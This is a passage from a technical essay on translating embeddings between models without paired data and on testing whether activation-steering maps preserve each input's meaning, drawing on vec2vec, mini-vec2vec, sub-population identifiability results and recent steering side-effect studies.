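As with CycleGAN, a wrong map that first rearranges the source embeddings can satisfy the adversarial, reconstruction and cycle losses perfectly. The geometry loss penalises every rearrangement that changes a dot product, which leaves only rotations and reflections unpenalised. So if the correct translation also preserves dot products, a wrong one can match it on all four losses only when some rotation or reflection leaves the source distribution unchanged.

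An ablation fits this account. In translation from a model called GTE to one called GTR, removing the geometry loss cut the share of correct matches from 91 per cent to zero. But so did removing the cycle loss or the classifiers in the intermediate space. Training is also unreliable. Between unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80 per cent correct matches in the time allowed. Judging by their count of fully trained models, Jha and colleagues seem to have trained each of the five reduced versions once. If each run had a one-in-five chance of success, all five would fail about a third of the time even if none of the removed parts mattered.

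### Same cosine, different counterparts

The training data were two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. For the test, Jha and colleagues embedded other passages with both models, so they knew each counterpart, and scored the translations in batches of 8,192. They used three measures:

- Mean cosine is the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and its true counterpart, with 1 meaning the same direction.
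- Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose true counterpart is closer than any other candidate.
- Mean rank is the average position of the true counterpart when all candidates are sorted by closeness. A perfect translator scores 1, and random order gives about 4,096.

They compared vec2vec with an optimal-transport baseline that had an easier problem. It received embeddings of the same 8,192 texts from both models, so every right partner was present, and it only had to find the pairing. They tried several solvers and reported the one with the best rank. These are the results from GTR to another small model, E5, on the original kind of text and on medical records:

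| Texts | Method | Mean cosine | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No translation | 0.03 | 0.00 | 4,083 |
| Natural Questions | Optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 3,888 |
| Natural Questions | vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| Medical records | Optimal transport | 0.93 | 0.00 | 4,010 |
| Medical records | vec2vec | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 |

On Natural Questions, the two methods have the same mean cosine similarity, but vec2vec finds 84 per cent of the counterparts and the baseline finds almost none.

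The baseline produces a coupling, which can split a source point among many targets, and its 0.83 is the cosine computed for the weighted average of those targets. When a coupling spreads its mass widely, these averages all lie near the overall mean and so vary far less than real E5 embeddings. The 0.83 is therefore not a case of a well-matched distribution with the wrong pairing.

An output near the mean can still score well. If all embeddings have length 1 and their mean is m, a map that sends every text to m has a mean cosine of

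$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{m\cdot v_i}{\lVert m\rVert} = \frac{m \cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert} = \lVert m\rVert.$$

The mean is long in these models, at roughly 30 to 70 per cent of an embedding's length according to *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025). The baseline's other results also suggest that its cosine mostly reflects the mean. Its cosine was 0.83 or 0.84 when translating into E5 from each of four models, although it found none of the counterparts from two of those models and all of them from the other two.

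The baseline does include an exact match of distributions, though. For top-1 accuracy, Jha and colleagues also derived a one-to-one assignment from the coupling and kept whichever method scored higher. That assignment uses each E5 embedding exactly once, so its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the target set, but it still matches fewer than one text in 200 correctly.

The solver in this case was Gromov–Wasserstein, a form of optimal transport that compares distances within one set with distances within the other. It failed even though it also used pairwise geometry, so an algorithm can miss information that is present in the data.

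Ordinary optimal transport matched embeddings between GTE, E5 and Stella with a top-1 accuracy of 1.00 in all six directions. All three models were built from the same pretrained network, BERT, and their coordinates were still so similar that untranslated embeddings matched their counterparts at least 99 per cent of the time. Minimising movement works when counterparts start out close together, as most steering methods assume they do.

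### Which run to trust

Because training was unstable, Jha and colleagues trained from several starting points and kept the best run. They judged convergence by top-1 accuracy, which requires true pairs, so someone without any pairs can't judge convergence this way.

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) fit rotations between unpaired sets in *From Pairwise to Collective*. They warn that their training objective can be high even when the matches are wrong, so they check a map by testing whether maps fitted between other models pair up the same items.

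A translator from a good run can also fail on new material. On medical records, vec2vec's mean cosine from GTR to E5 barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82, but top-1 accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent. The rank of 1,414 was still much better than chance, so the translation kept some coarse content. Medical records resemble one another more than encyclopedia passages do, so telling them apart requires a more precise map, and few of their disease names occur in the training data. Other pairs of models did better, with 60 per cent accuracy on the same records from Granite to GTR.

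### When geometry is enough

Later work suggests that vec2vec's instability comes from its training method more than from the problem. Dar's mini-vec2vec has no adversarial training and uses an almost rigid linear map. It works like this:

1. Subtract each set's mean, scale every embedding to length 1, and divide each set into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters so that the similarities among the centres on one side agree as well as possible with those on the other. Repeat this 30 times with new clusterings, because any one matching may be wrong.
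3. Describe each text by its similarity to every matched centre. Give each source text a provisional partner, the average of the 50 target texts with the most similar descriptions.
4. Fit the rotation or reflection that best maps source texts to their partners. Then translate, find new partners nearby and refit, many times over.

With about 26,000 texts on each side, the method reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.98 and a mean rank of 1.06 from GTR to E5. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card. Its mean cosine was only 0.49, much lower than vec2vec's even though it translates better, because Dar removes the shared mean before measuring. The method did need some tuning. Between GTR and GTE, it often settled on a worse solution until Dar used 30 clusters, and detecting this again required true pairs. Even these worse solutions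 found about 90 per cent of the counterparts.

The result is strong evidence that these models arrange texts in nearly the same shape, and that the shape is irregular enough for the arrangements to line up in only one way. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the similar shape. Under stated conditions on their training, models trained separately on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Means and covariances do not determine this rotation, so finding it without paired examples requires more detailed information about the shape.

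The similarity is weaker between images and text. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, fitted rotations between 7 image models and 3 language models, using separate sets of images and captions. They scored each map by the fraction of candidates that ranked above the true match, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec generally scored close to chance. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and their own method, which improves the matching of clusters, averaged 0.154. This is accurate enough to sort pictures into broad categories, but not to find the right caption. By comparison, a model trained on 400 million image–caption pairs scored 0.0006.

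They also found that the similarity between two models' geometries predicts whether unpaired fitting will work. The standard similarity measure compares how the models arrange corresponding inputs, so this prediction is hard to make without pairs.

Yin and colleagues improved the geometry by using several image models and several language models. They ran all the image models on the same images and all the language models on the same captions, combined each group into one space, and fitted a single rotation between the two spaces. Across 21 pairs of models and five random seeds, fitting each pair separately failed in 68 of 105 cases, by their threshold of 0.05. The combined fit failed in none, and the average score fell from 0.146 to 0.010. The method requires running every model in a group on the same data, but this is easier than collecting captions for images.

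### What geometry leaves open

In the film-review example, shared geometry excludes some wrong maps but not the flipping map F. Reversing the content coordinate is a reflection, so F preserves the distance between any two reviews. Forbidding reflections wouldn't help, because a half-turn also swaps the two source points. When the source set has a symmetry like this, distances alone can't determine which map is correct.

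A penalty on changed distances would count against the flexible maps that swap unfavourable reviews with only some of the favourable ones, because these maps separate favourable reviews that were originally close together.

Restricting the maps to a smaller class, such as those that only add a constant, rules out alternatives less selectively. This requires no extra data, but it assumes something about the network, and it excludes the right map if the later layers read content with the opposite sign for polite reviews.

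These successes may also not carry over to steering, because the two sets of embeddings came from the same collection of texts. They therefore had the same mix of content, and every text had a counterpart. A researcher who collects toxic and harmless comments can't assume either. If the mixes differ, an exact match between the distributions can't preserve the content of every comment, even if the two sets have the same geometry.

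### Several sub-populations, one map

Another source of information is a trait that the map should leave alone, such as a film's genre. It divides each set into sub-populations. The researcher then looks for one map that matches every source sub-population to its target counterpart. Suppose a third of the rude reviews are about comedies and the rest are about war films, and the polite reviews have the same proportions:

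| Reviews | Favourable in both sets | Favourable after F |
|---|---|---|
| Comedies | 70% | 30% |
| War films | 40% | 60% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

F still matches the two full sets but fails for each genre. Any two sub-populations with different mixes rule out F, because at least one of the mixes must differ from 50 per cent.

Shrestha and Fu proved a general version of this idea. They assume that the right map is continuous and invertible, and that it sends each source sub-population exactly to the target sub-population with the same trait. Their "sufficiently diverse condition" requires that, for any two separate, connected, open regions, at least one sub-population has different shares of its points in the two regions. If the condition holds, the right map is the only continuous, invertible map that matches all the sub-populations.

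The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a wrong map also matches every sub-population's distribution. Applying it and then the inverse of the right map gives a map R that rearranges the source but preserves every sub-population's distribution. Since R isn't the identity, it moves some point x. By continuity, it moves a small enough ball around x to a region that doesn't overlap the ball. The ball and that region must therefore contain the same share of every sub-population, which contradicts the condition.

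As worded, the condition is too strict to hold for finitely many sub-populations with continuous densities in two or more dimensions. Regions there can have any shape, so one can build two regions, each from a few small discs joined by thin threads, and adjust the discs until every sub-population has equal shares in both. The argument still works with a weaker condition, that no two points have the same ratios between the sub-populations' densities. Shrinking a ball around x shows that these ratios must be the same at x and R(x), so R can't move any point.

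Matching a few sub-populations separately can rule out some wrong maps. In the example, comedies make up 47 per cent of favourable reviews and 20 per cent of unfavourable ones. A map that matches the distribution of each genre must send every point to one with the same proportion of comedies, so it can't exchange favourable reviews with unfavourable ones, however flexible it is. It can still exchange two favourable reviews that differ in some other respect. A researcher should therefore choose traits whose frequency varies with the content that matters.

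To fix every individual counterpart in d dimensions, the argument needs at least d + 1 sub-populations, or 1,281 for the activations of GPT-2 large. This is because k sub-populations give only k − 1 independent ratios, and a continuous function can't assign a different list of fewer than d numbers to every point in d dimensions. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* reports that two sub-populations are enough, but this is true only when the condition holds. It fails for two equally wide, round Gaussians, which share a reflection across the line through their centres in a plane and every rotation around that line in higher dimensions.

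Shrestha and Fu also derive a probability of success that rises quickly with the number of sub-populations, but their proof assumes that failures of the condition are independent across pairs of sub-populations. In practice, the failures are probably correlated. For example, if a film's genre is unrelated to its sound quality, adding more genres won't help match complaints about sound to the right counterparts.

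A second theorem bounds the error when only small regions violate the condition. If these regions are at most r across, and the correct map stretches distances by at most a factor of L, each output is within 2rL of the correct output.

### What sub-populations did in experiments

In a two-dimensional test with three Gaussian groups, Shrestha and Fu's method and the plain CycleGAN objective both matched the target distribution well, but only their method paired the points correctly. The ratio argument requires at least three groups in a plane. The average error fell as the number of groups rose, and results were much more consistent from run to run with five groups than with two.

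They then translated handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, using the ten digit labels as the trait. They measured two distances, for which lower is better: LPIPS, the perceptual distance from each output to its true counterpart, and FID, the distance between the distributions of outputs and real target images.

| Method | Distance to the true image (LPIPS) | Distance between distributions (FID) |
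|---|---|---|
| Sub-populations matched | 0.11 | 16.07 |
| Plain CycleGAN objective | 0.34 | 16.11 |
| U-GAT-IT | 0.25 | 11.67 |

The first two methods matched the target distribution almost equally well, but CycleGAN's outputs were three times as far from the right images as the other's. U-GAT-IT, another unpaired method, matched the distribution best but still had more than twice the error of the method that used labels.

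The theorem doesn't explain all of this success. Images of different digits hardly overlap, so the ratios identify the digit and little else. The labels stop 2s from becoming 6s, but they don't determine which rotated 2 belongs to which upright one. The network's bias toward simple maps presumably determined those matches, since one rotation works for every image. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* also relies on non-overlapping sub-populations to make its training practical, although the diversity condition can't hold for them.

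Labels can be easy to produce, and even fairly inaccurate ones can work. For translating celebrity photographs into cartoon faces, Shrestha and Fu had an image–text model label the cartoons' hair colour. In the digit task, they gave random labels to 40 per cent of the training images and the perceptual distance stayed at 0.10. It rose to 0.19 with half the labels random and to 0.25 with 60 per cent. Random errors do little harm because they mix the groups in the same way on both sides, so the right map still matches each mixed group. Errors that differ between the sides can do more harm. For example, a labeller who can recognise comedies only in polite reviews would create groups that the right map doesn't match.

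The same applies when the two styles really do differ in their mix of opinions. If 70 per cent of the rude comedy reviews are favourable but 90 per cent of the polite ones are, converting the rude reviews to match the polite ones exactly must change the opinion in at least a fifth of them. Dividing the data by genre helps only if the share of favourable reviews within each genre is the same in both styles.

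### A few true pairs

Shrestha and Fu point out that a true pair is the extreme case of a sub-population, with a single member on each side. In the film-review example, knowing that (0, +1) belongs with (3, +1) is enough to exclude F, because F sends (0, +1) to (3, −1).

A pair also works when the usual assumptions are wrong. In the network that reverses the content sign for polite reviews, the pair would be (0, +1) and (3, −1), which excludes T and selects F, whereas least movement would have chosen T. Using the two genres also gives the right answer here, because 70 per cent of the polite comedy reviews would lie at (3, −1), and only F sends the favourable ones there. Pairs and sub-populations provide information about the target side that the distances between the two sets don't.

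The number of pairs needed to determine the map depends on what else constrains it. If only two maps are possible, one pair on which they differ is enough. With no other constraints, a rotation or reflection in d dimensions needs d pairs pointing in independent directions, and a general affine map needs d + 1. No finite number of pairs determines a fully flexible map, because it can match every known pair and still rearrange the points in between. Pairs therefore work best alongside shared geometry or a simple class of maps, which make it possible to infer the remaining counterparts from the known ones.

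Several recent methods combine them in this way:

- Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, use 100 to 500 pairs as anchors. They describe every image and every text by its similarity to the anchors on its own side, which puts both in the same coordinates. Optimal transport then pairs the rest.
- *SOTAlign* (2026) fits a linear map to a small paired set, then uses unpaired images and texts to train a more flexible one.
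- Schnaus and colleagues add known pairs to both the matching of clusters and the fitting of the rotation. With up to 100 pairs, their method clearly outperformed earlier ones.

Collecting pairs isn't always the best use of effort. On one difficult combination of an image model and a language model, Yin and colleagues reached a score of 0.023 with 1,000 pairs, and 0.020 by pooling several models without any pairs. On another combination, using pairs and pooling together gave the lowest errors at every number of pairs they tested.

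For steering, most of the effort goes into writing the counterparts, and some inputs may not have one. Mistakes do more harm when there are few pairs. If the single pair in the film-review example were wrong, the fit would produce a map that is wrong for every input. The pairs should also cover the range of content the map will be used on. Fifty pairs of comedy reviews do little to constrain how a flexible map treats reviews of war films.

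Finally, the fit has to use the pairing. Subtracting the two means discards it, as does fitting only means and covariances. A suitable objective adds a term such as

$$\sum_i \lVert T(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$$

over the known pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, with enough weight that a close match elsewhere can't outvote it. In the film-review example, this term is zero for T. For F it is 4 per pair, however well F matches the distributions.

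## How to test whether each input kept its meaning

A map fitted with true pairs can still fail on new inputs, and one fitted without any can be right, so a researcher has to test the map by following individual inputs through it. Totals and averages hide errors that cancel out. The steps below are listed in order. The researcher names the content, sets aside pairs and trains the content classifiers before fitting the map, so that nobody can adjust the test to suit it.

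### Name the content and compare its mix

The test starts with a written list of what the map should leave unchanged. For the film reviews, this might include the opinion, the film and each specific complaint. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) uses "specificity" to mean changing only the target property. It notes that most earlier studies checked specificity only through fluency or benchmark scores, if at all, and adds a separate check for properties closely related to the target. For instance, a researcher who makes a model refuse harmful requests should check that it still answers harmless ones that sound similar.

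The list should be longer than intuition suggests. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in these side effects, so it is a poor guide to which behaviours need checking.

The next step is to label a sample from each set and compare the proportions of each kind of content. If they differ, no exact match can preserve every input's content, so it is better to rebalance the sets before fitting. The test inputs also need enough examples of each kind to score each one separately. If 95 per cent of the test reviews are favourable, a map that makes every review favourable will preserve 95 per cent of the opinions overall but none of the unfavourable ones.

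### Retrieve the right counterpart

Before fitting the map, the tester sets aside some true pairs, such as rude reviews and polite rewrites that say the same things. After fitting, the tester applies the map to each rude review's activation and ranks all the polite rewrites by closeness to the result. The main scores are the share of reviews whose own rewrite ranks first and the average rank of the right rewrite. Average similarity is not enough, since in the vec2vec experiments it was the same for a method that found most counterparts and one that found almost none.

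The candidates should include a near miss for each review, which is a polite text that differs from the true rewrite only in the opinion. In a real network, an activation also represents the film's title, its plot and much else. If no other candidate is about the same film, a map that preserves all of this but reverses the opinion may still put a review closest to its own rewrite. With the near miss included, that map would rank the near miss first.

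Two more measurements help interpret the score. Retrieval without any map shows how similar the pairs already were. Retrieval between two independent rewrites of the same review gives a rough ceiling, since even correct rewrites differ in wording.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) obtains pairs without any rewriting. It compares the change that a steering method makes to an activation with the change that a prompt asking for the same behaviour makes on the same input. The score is

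$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}} - \Delta_{\text{steering}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{prompt}}\rVert},$$

which is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering at all. Methods that steer a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they left activations further from the prompted ones than doing nothing would have. In later layers, their scores fell below 1.

A score below 1 doesn't show that content survived. In the film-review example, the right change is (3, 0), but the flipping map F changes (0, +1) by (3, −2). F scores 2/3, better than no steering, although it reverses every opinion. The prompt may also change the content, so someone should read the prompted outputs before treating them as correct.

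### Freeze the content classifiers

The next test needs content labels but no pairs. Before fitting the map, the evaluator trains a classifier for each kind of content on unmodified target activations and measures its accuracy on other target activations. The evaluator then freezes each classifier, applies it to the changed source activations and compares each prediction with the input's true label.

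The classifier should be trained on target activations because the later layers will process a changed rude review as a polite one. In the network that reads content with the opposite sign in polite reviews, the map T would pass a test that used a classifier trained on rude reviews, even though T changes the meaning of every input.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar design outside language models. Researchers moved the representations of abnormal recordings towards those of normal ones. They scored the results with classifiers for the target property and for other properties, all fitted to unsteered data and then kept fixed.

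A classifier trained on the changed activations can be accurate even when inputs have not kept their meaning, because it can learn to undo an invertible map. Even a linear classifier can do this if the map is affine. High accuracy therefore shows only that the changed activations still contain the information.

The film reviews show the difference. The third map in the table gives each review a polite position with an opinion drawn at random. Each cell is the best accuracy that the classifier can reach on the inputs it covers:

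| Map | Frozen classifier | Retrained on changed activations | Retrained on changed and target activations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended map T | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flipping map F | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Random opinion | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Retraining on the changed activations alone hides the reversal completely. Training on both sets reveals it, but in the last row, the ordinary target reviews raise the accuracy and make the damage look smaller. Comparing a frozen classifier with a retrained one is more informative. If only the frozen one fails, the content is still present, but in a form that the later layers will process incorrectly. If both fail, the map has probably destroyed the content.

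### Compare the outputs one by one

A classifier may rely on information that the later layers ignore, so the test should also check the model's outputs. The experimenter should choose the steering strength on separate data and then keep it fixed, as *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) does, to avoid picking a strength that happens to pass the test. The model then generates outputs for each input with and without the map, using the same random seeds, and someone who doesn't know which outputs were steered labels their content.

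An output can pass a test of the target property and still be wrong. *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a legal case in which a model's unsteered answer reinforced an ethnic bias. The steered answer stated that the person was not involved, despite evidence suggesting otherwise. A classifier that tests only for ethnic bias could count the steered answer as a success.

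The labels go into a table of content before against content after. Here is a possible result for 100 film reviews:

| Before the map | Favourable after | Unfavourable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Twenty of the 100 reviews now express the opposite opinion, but the totals are the same because half the reviews are favourable both before and after. The changes are visible only in the two cells that count reviews whose opinion changed.

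*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a cue in the prompt. It reports how many pieces of reasoning gained an acknowledgement through steering and how many lost one, although its main measure is the difference between the two. For the film reviews, that difference would be 10 − 10 = 0.

Labelling errors can look like swaps. Suppose the original opinions are known, but the labeller misreads 10 per cent of the outputs. A perfect map then appears to change 10 reviews in 100. The map in the table appears to change 26, made up of 18 of the 20 real swaps and 8 of the other 80 reviews. Labelling ordinary polite reviews whose opinions are known measures the labeller's error rate. Comparing two unsteered runs with different seeds shows how much the content varies by chance.

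The number of inputs limits how precisely one can estimate the swap rate. If labelling is perfect and 20 of 100 inputs are swapped, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 13 to 29 per cent. Finding no swaps in 60 inputs rules out only rates above about 5 per cent.

A correct output also doesn't prove that the activation reached its counterpart. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering with direct edits to the part of the activation that stores a state the model is tracking. Steering produced the intended next state in 64.3 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 80 per cent for direct editing. But the steering change was 2.19 times as large, and its median cosine similarity with the direct edit was only 0.254. Changes this different could lead to different answers when the model uses the same activation for something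 else, so the output test doesn't replace retrieval.

### What the usual scores can show

Most steering papers report some of the following scores. They take little compute and can reveal a bad map, but none of them measures whether individual source inputs kept their content.

- A target-style classifier shows whether the style changed. Even a map that turns every rude review into the same polite one gets a perfect score.
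- A distance between distributions shows whether the changed set resembles the target set. It can rule out a map that gives every review the same activation, but not F.
- Perplexity on the model's own output shows whether the text is fluent. Garbled text is a good reason to reject a map.
- MMLU and perplexity on Wikipedia text show whether the map harms inputs that it was not meant to change.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a study of steering and social bias, accordingly uses MMLU and Wikipedia perplexity only as "limited capability probes".

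### Run the tests on a deliberately wrong map

One can also test the tests. As shown earlier, many rotations leave a mean and covariance matrix unchanged. Let m and S be the mean and covariance of the source activations after the fitted map T, and let Q be any rotation or reflection. The control applies T and then

$$C(z) = m + S^{1/2}\, Q\, S^{-1/2}(z - m).$$

C moves individual activations but preserves their mean and covariance, so any score that depends only on those two stays the same. If the score on a supposed test of content also stays the same when C moves content, the test isn't measuring individual inputs.

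A random Q may produce activations unlike any that the network normally holds, and the text may then fall apart. Perplexity would rise, but this wouldn't show that perplexity measures content. A gentler control reverses one kind of content. If a frozen linear classifier scores that content as w·z, use

$$C(z) = z - \frac{2\, w\cdot(z - m)}{w^\top S w}\; S w.$$

This is a reflection of the kind above. It reverses the content score around its mean and leaves unchanged every linear score uncorrelated with it. It needs no matrix inverse, so it works even with a few dozen examples. For the film reviews, w is (0, 1), and applying this reflection after T gives exactly F.

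A second control shuffles the changed activations, so that each input receives another input's result. This preserves the whole distribution, not just two statistics. Shuffling only among inputs with the same content label is stricter still. The table shows how the tests respond to each control:

| Test | Reverse one content score | Shuffle all results | Shuffle within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
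| Means and covariances | same | same | same |
| Other distribution distances, target-style classifier | may change | same | same |
| Linear content classifier, retrained | same | changes | same |
| Content classifier, frozen | changes | changes | same |
| Retrieval of true pairs, with near misses | changes | changes | changes |

Only retrieval responds to all three. The frozen classifier can't detect the last kind of shuffling because it checks the label, not the individual.

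Steering researchers often use controls to test whether the learned direction matters or whether any similar vector would have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering vectors with others of equal length, with vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and with vectors that disturb the model's unrelated output equally. A steering vector can pass all of these controls and still change the content of some inputs.

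### What studies of side effects have found

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues use "intervention fidelity" to mean the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. They steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and aggregate scores hid the difference. They hypothesise that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours by concentrating activations in fewer directions.

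Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement. They steered three models with difference-of-means vectors for 47 to 52 behaviours at varying strengths, generating about 128,000 texts per model. A separate model scored the texts for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

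Much of this may not be a loss of content, since a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variation. But the measurement may miss some changes to individual inputs, because each reported effect is an average over prompts. If steering raised a score by half a point on half the prompts and lowered it by half a point on the rest, the reported effect would be zero.

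Steering can also change what a text describes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered generated stories towards social events, using 100 matched random seeds for each condition. At the strongest setting, the measure for "internal" events fell by 16 percentage points and the measure for "world-state" events fell by 24.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, including ordinary prompting. One of their 15 measures is whether a response addresses its own instruction, which comes closer to testing individual content than MMLU does. The table gives some results for the smaller model. A judge model scored both the target concept and relevance from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model:

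| Method | Gain in target concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| LoReFT (learned map) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| A-PSR (learned vector, strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The difference of means expressed the concept less than prompting did and lost more relevance. Two learned methods in the table expressed it more but also lost more relevance. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects with equal weight, no activation-steering method achieved a stronger effect than prompting without more side effects. The relevance losses in the other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish) are a reason to include test inputs unlike those used for fitting. Measuring relevance would still not detect F, because a polite review with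 the wrong opinion still answers a request for a film review.

### Limit where the map applies

One way to reduce side effects is to leave most inputs alone. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* adds a gate g, a classifier that estimates from 0 to 1 how much an activation resembles the source set. The changed activation is

$$T'(a) = (1 - g(a))\,a + g(a)\,T(a),$$

so a value near 0 leaves the activation almost unchanged and a value near 1 applies the full map. The gate learns from 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless "control" sentences.

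In another version, the gate and the map train together. The point-by-point penalty keeps each control sentence's activation close to its original, which in effect fits the map on true pairs without having to collect them. In Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), increasing the penalty's weight from 0.02 to 10 raised MMLU accuracy from 59.9 to 60.7 per cent, almost matching the unsteered model's 60.8. Toxicity rose only from 12.3 to 13.3 per cent, compared with 25.5 without steering. At a weight of 50, toxicity returned to 23.1 per cent because almost no steering remained.

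The gate also allows stronger steering where it opens. With the same limits on the loss of fluency and exam accuracy, LinEAS reduced toxicity in this model to 9.8 per cent alone and to 4.0 per cent with the separately trained gate. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, the gate classified 76 to 80 per cent correctly, depending on the model.

Dalili and colleagues use a gate for a different purpose, to handle inputs unlike any in the fitting data. Their method measures how far a prompt's activation is from the stored examples and weakens or disables steering when that distance is unusually large.

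A gate leaves the inputs it excludes unchanged, but it doesn't ensure that the inputs it lets through are paired correctly. Suppose a perfect gate opens for every rude review and stays closed for every polite one. Both T and F then leave every control review unchanged, so the penalty is zero for both, but F still reverses the opinion of every rude review. Gates also don't correct for differing content mixes.

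Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) address both parts of the problem with Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT), a method for making image generators safer. They had a language model write 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, such as a spiderweb tattoo with and without a swastika. If $z_u$ and $z_s$ are the activations for the two prompts in a pair, training minimises

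$$\lVert z_s - T(z_u)\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert z_s - T(z_s)\rVert.$$

The first term moves each unsafe activation towards its own safe partner, and the second keeps safe activations where they are. A gate can then restrict the map to activations that resemble unsafe ones. The box gate in the table requires every coordinate to be in the range found in unsafe examples, and the ellipsoid gate also takes account of how coordinates vary together. The results are for the image generator Infinity. The CLIP score measures how well images fit their captions, here for ordinary, harmless captions:

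| Method | Gate | Unsafe images from unsafe prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Linear-AcT | none | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Linear-AcT | box | 13.5% | 0.25 |
| Linear-AcT | ellipsoid | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| CAT (λ = 0.5) | none | 2.2% | 0.18 |
| CAT (λ = 0.5) | box | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Without a gate, Linear-AcT produced no unsafe images, but its images barely matched their captions. Adding gates recovered part of the quality but let some unsafe images through. CAT with the box gate kept nearly all the quality. The rows use different steering strengths, so the gates don't explain all the differences. In a second generator, Z-Image, the best version of CAT had no gate, which suggests that the penalty on safe inputs can do much of what a gate does.

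Neither column shows whether an image from an unsafe prompt kept the rest of its scene. Chrabąszcz and colleagues show Linear-AcT replacing a picture of a gunshot wound with an unrelated identity photo of a man, which counts as a safe image. CAT's examples look much better, with a gory wolf feast becoming a peaceful gathering of animals, but examples don't show how often each method keeps the scene. The 230 prompt pairs (10 per cent) that they kept out of training could be used to measure this. For each pair, one could check whether the steered image from the unsafe prompt fits its safe partner's caption better than the other 229 safe captions.
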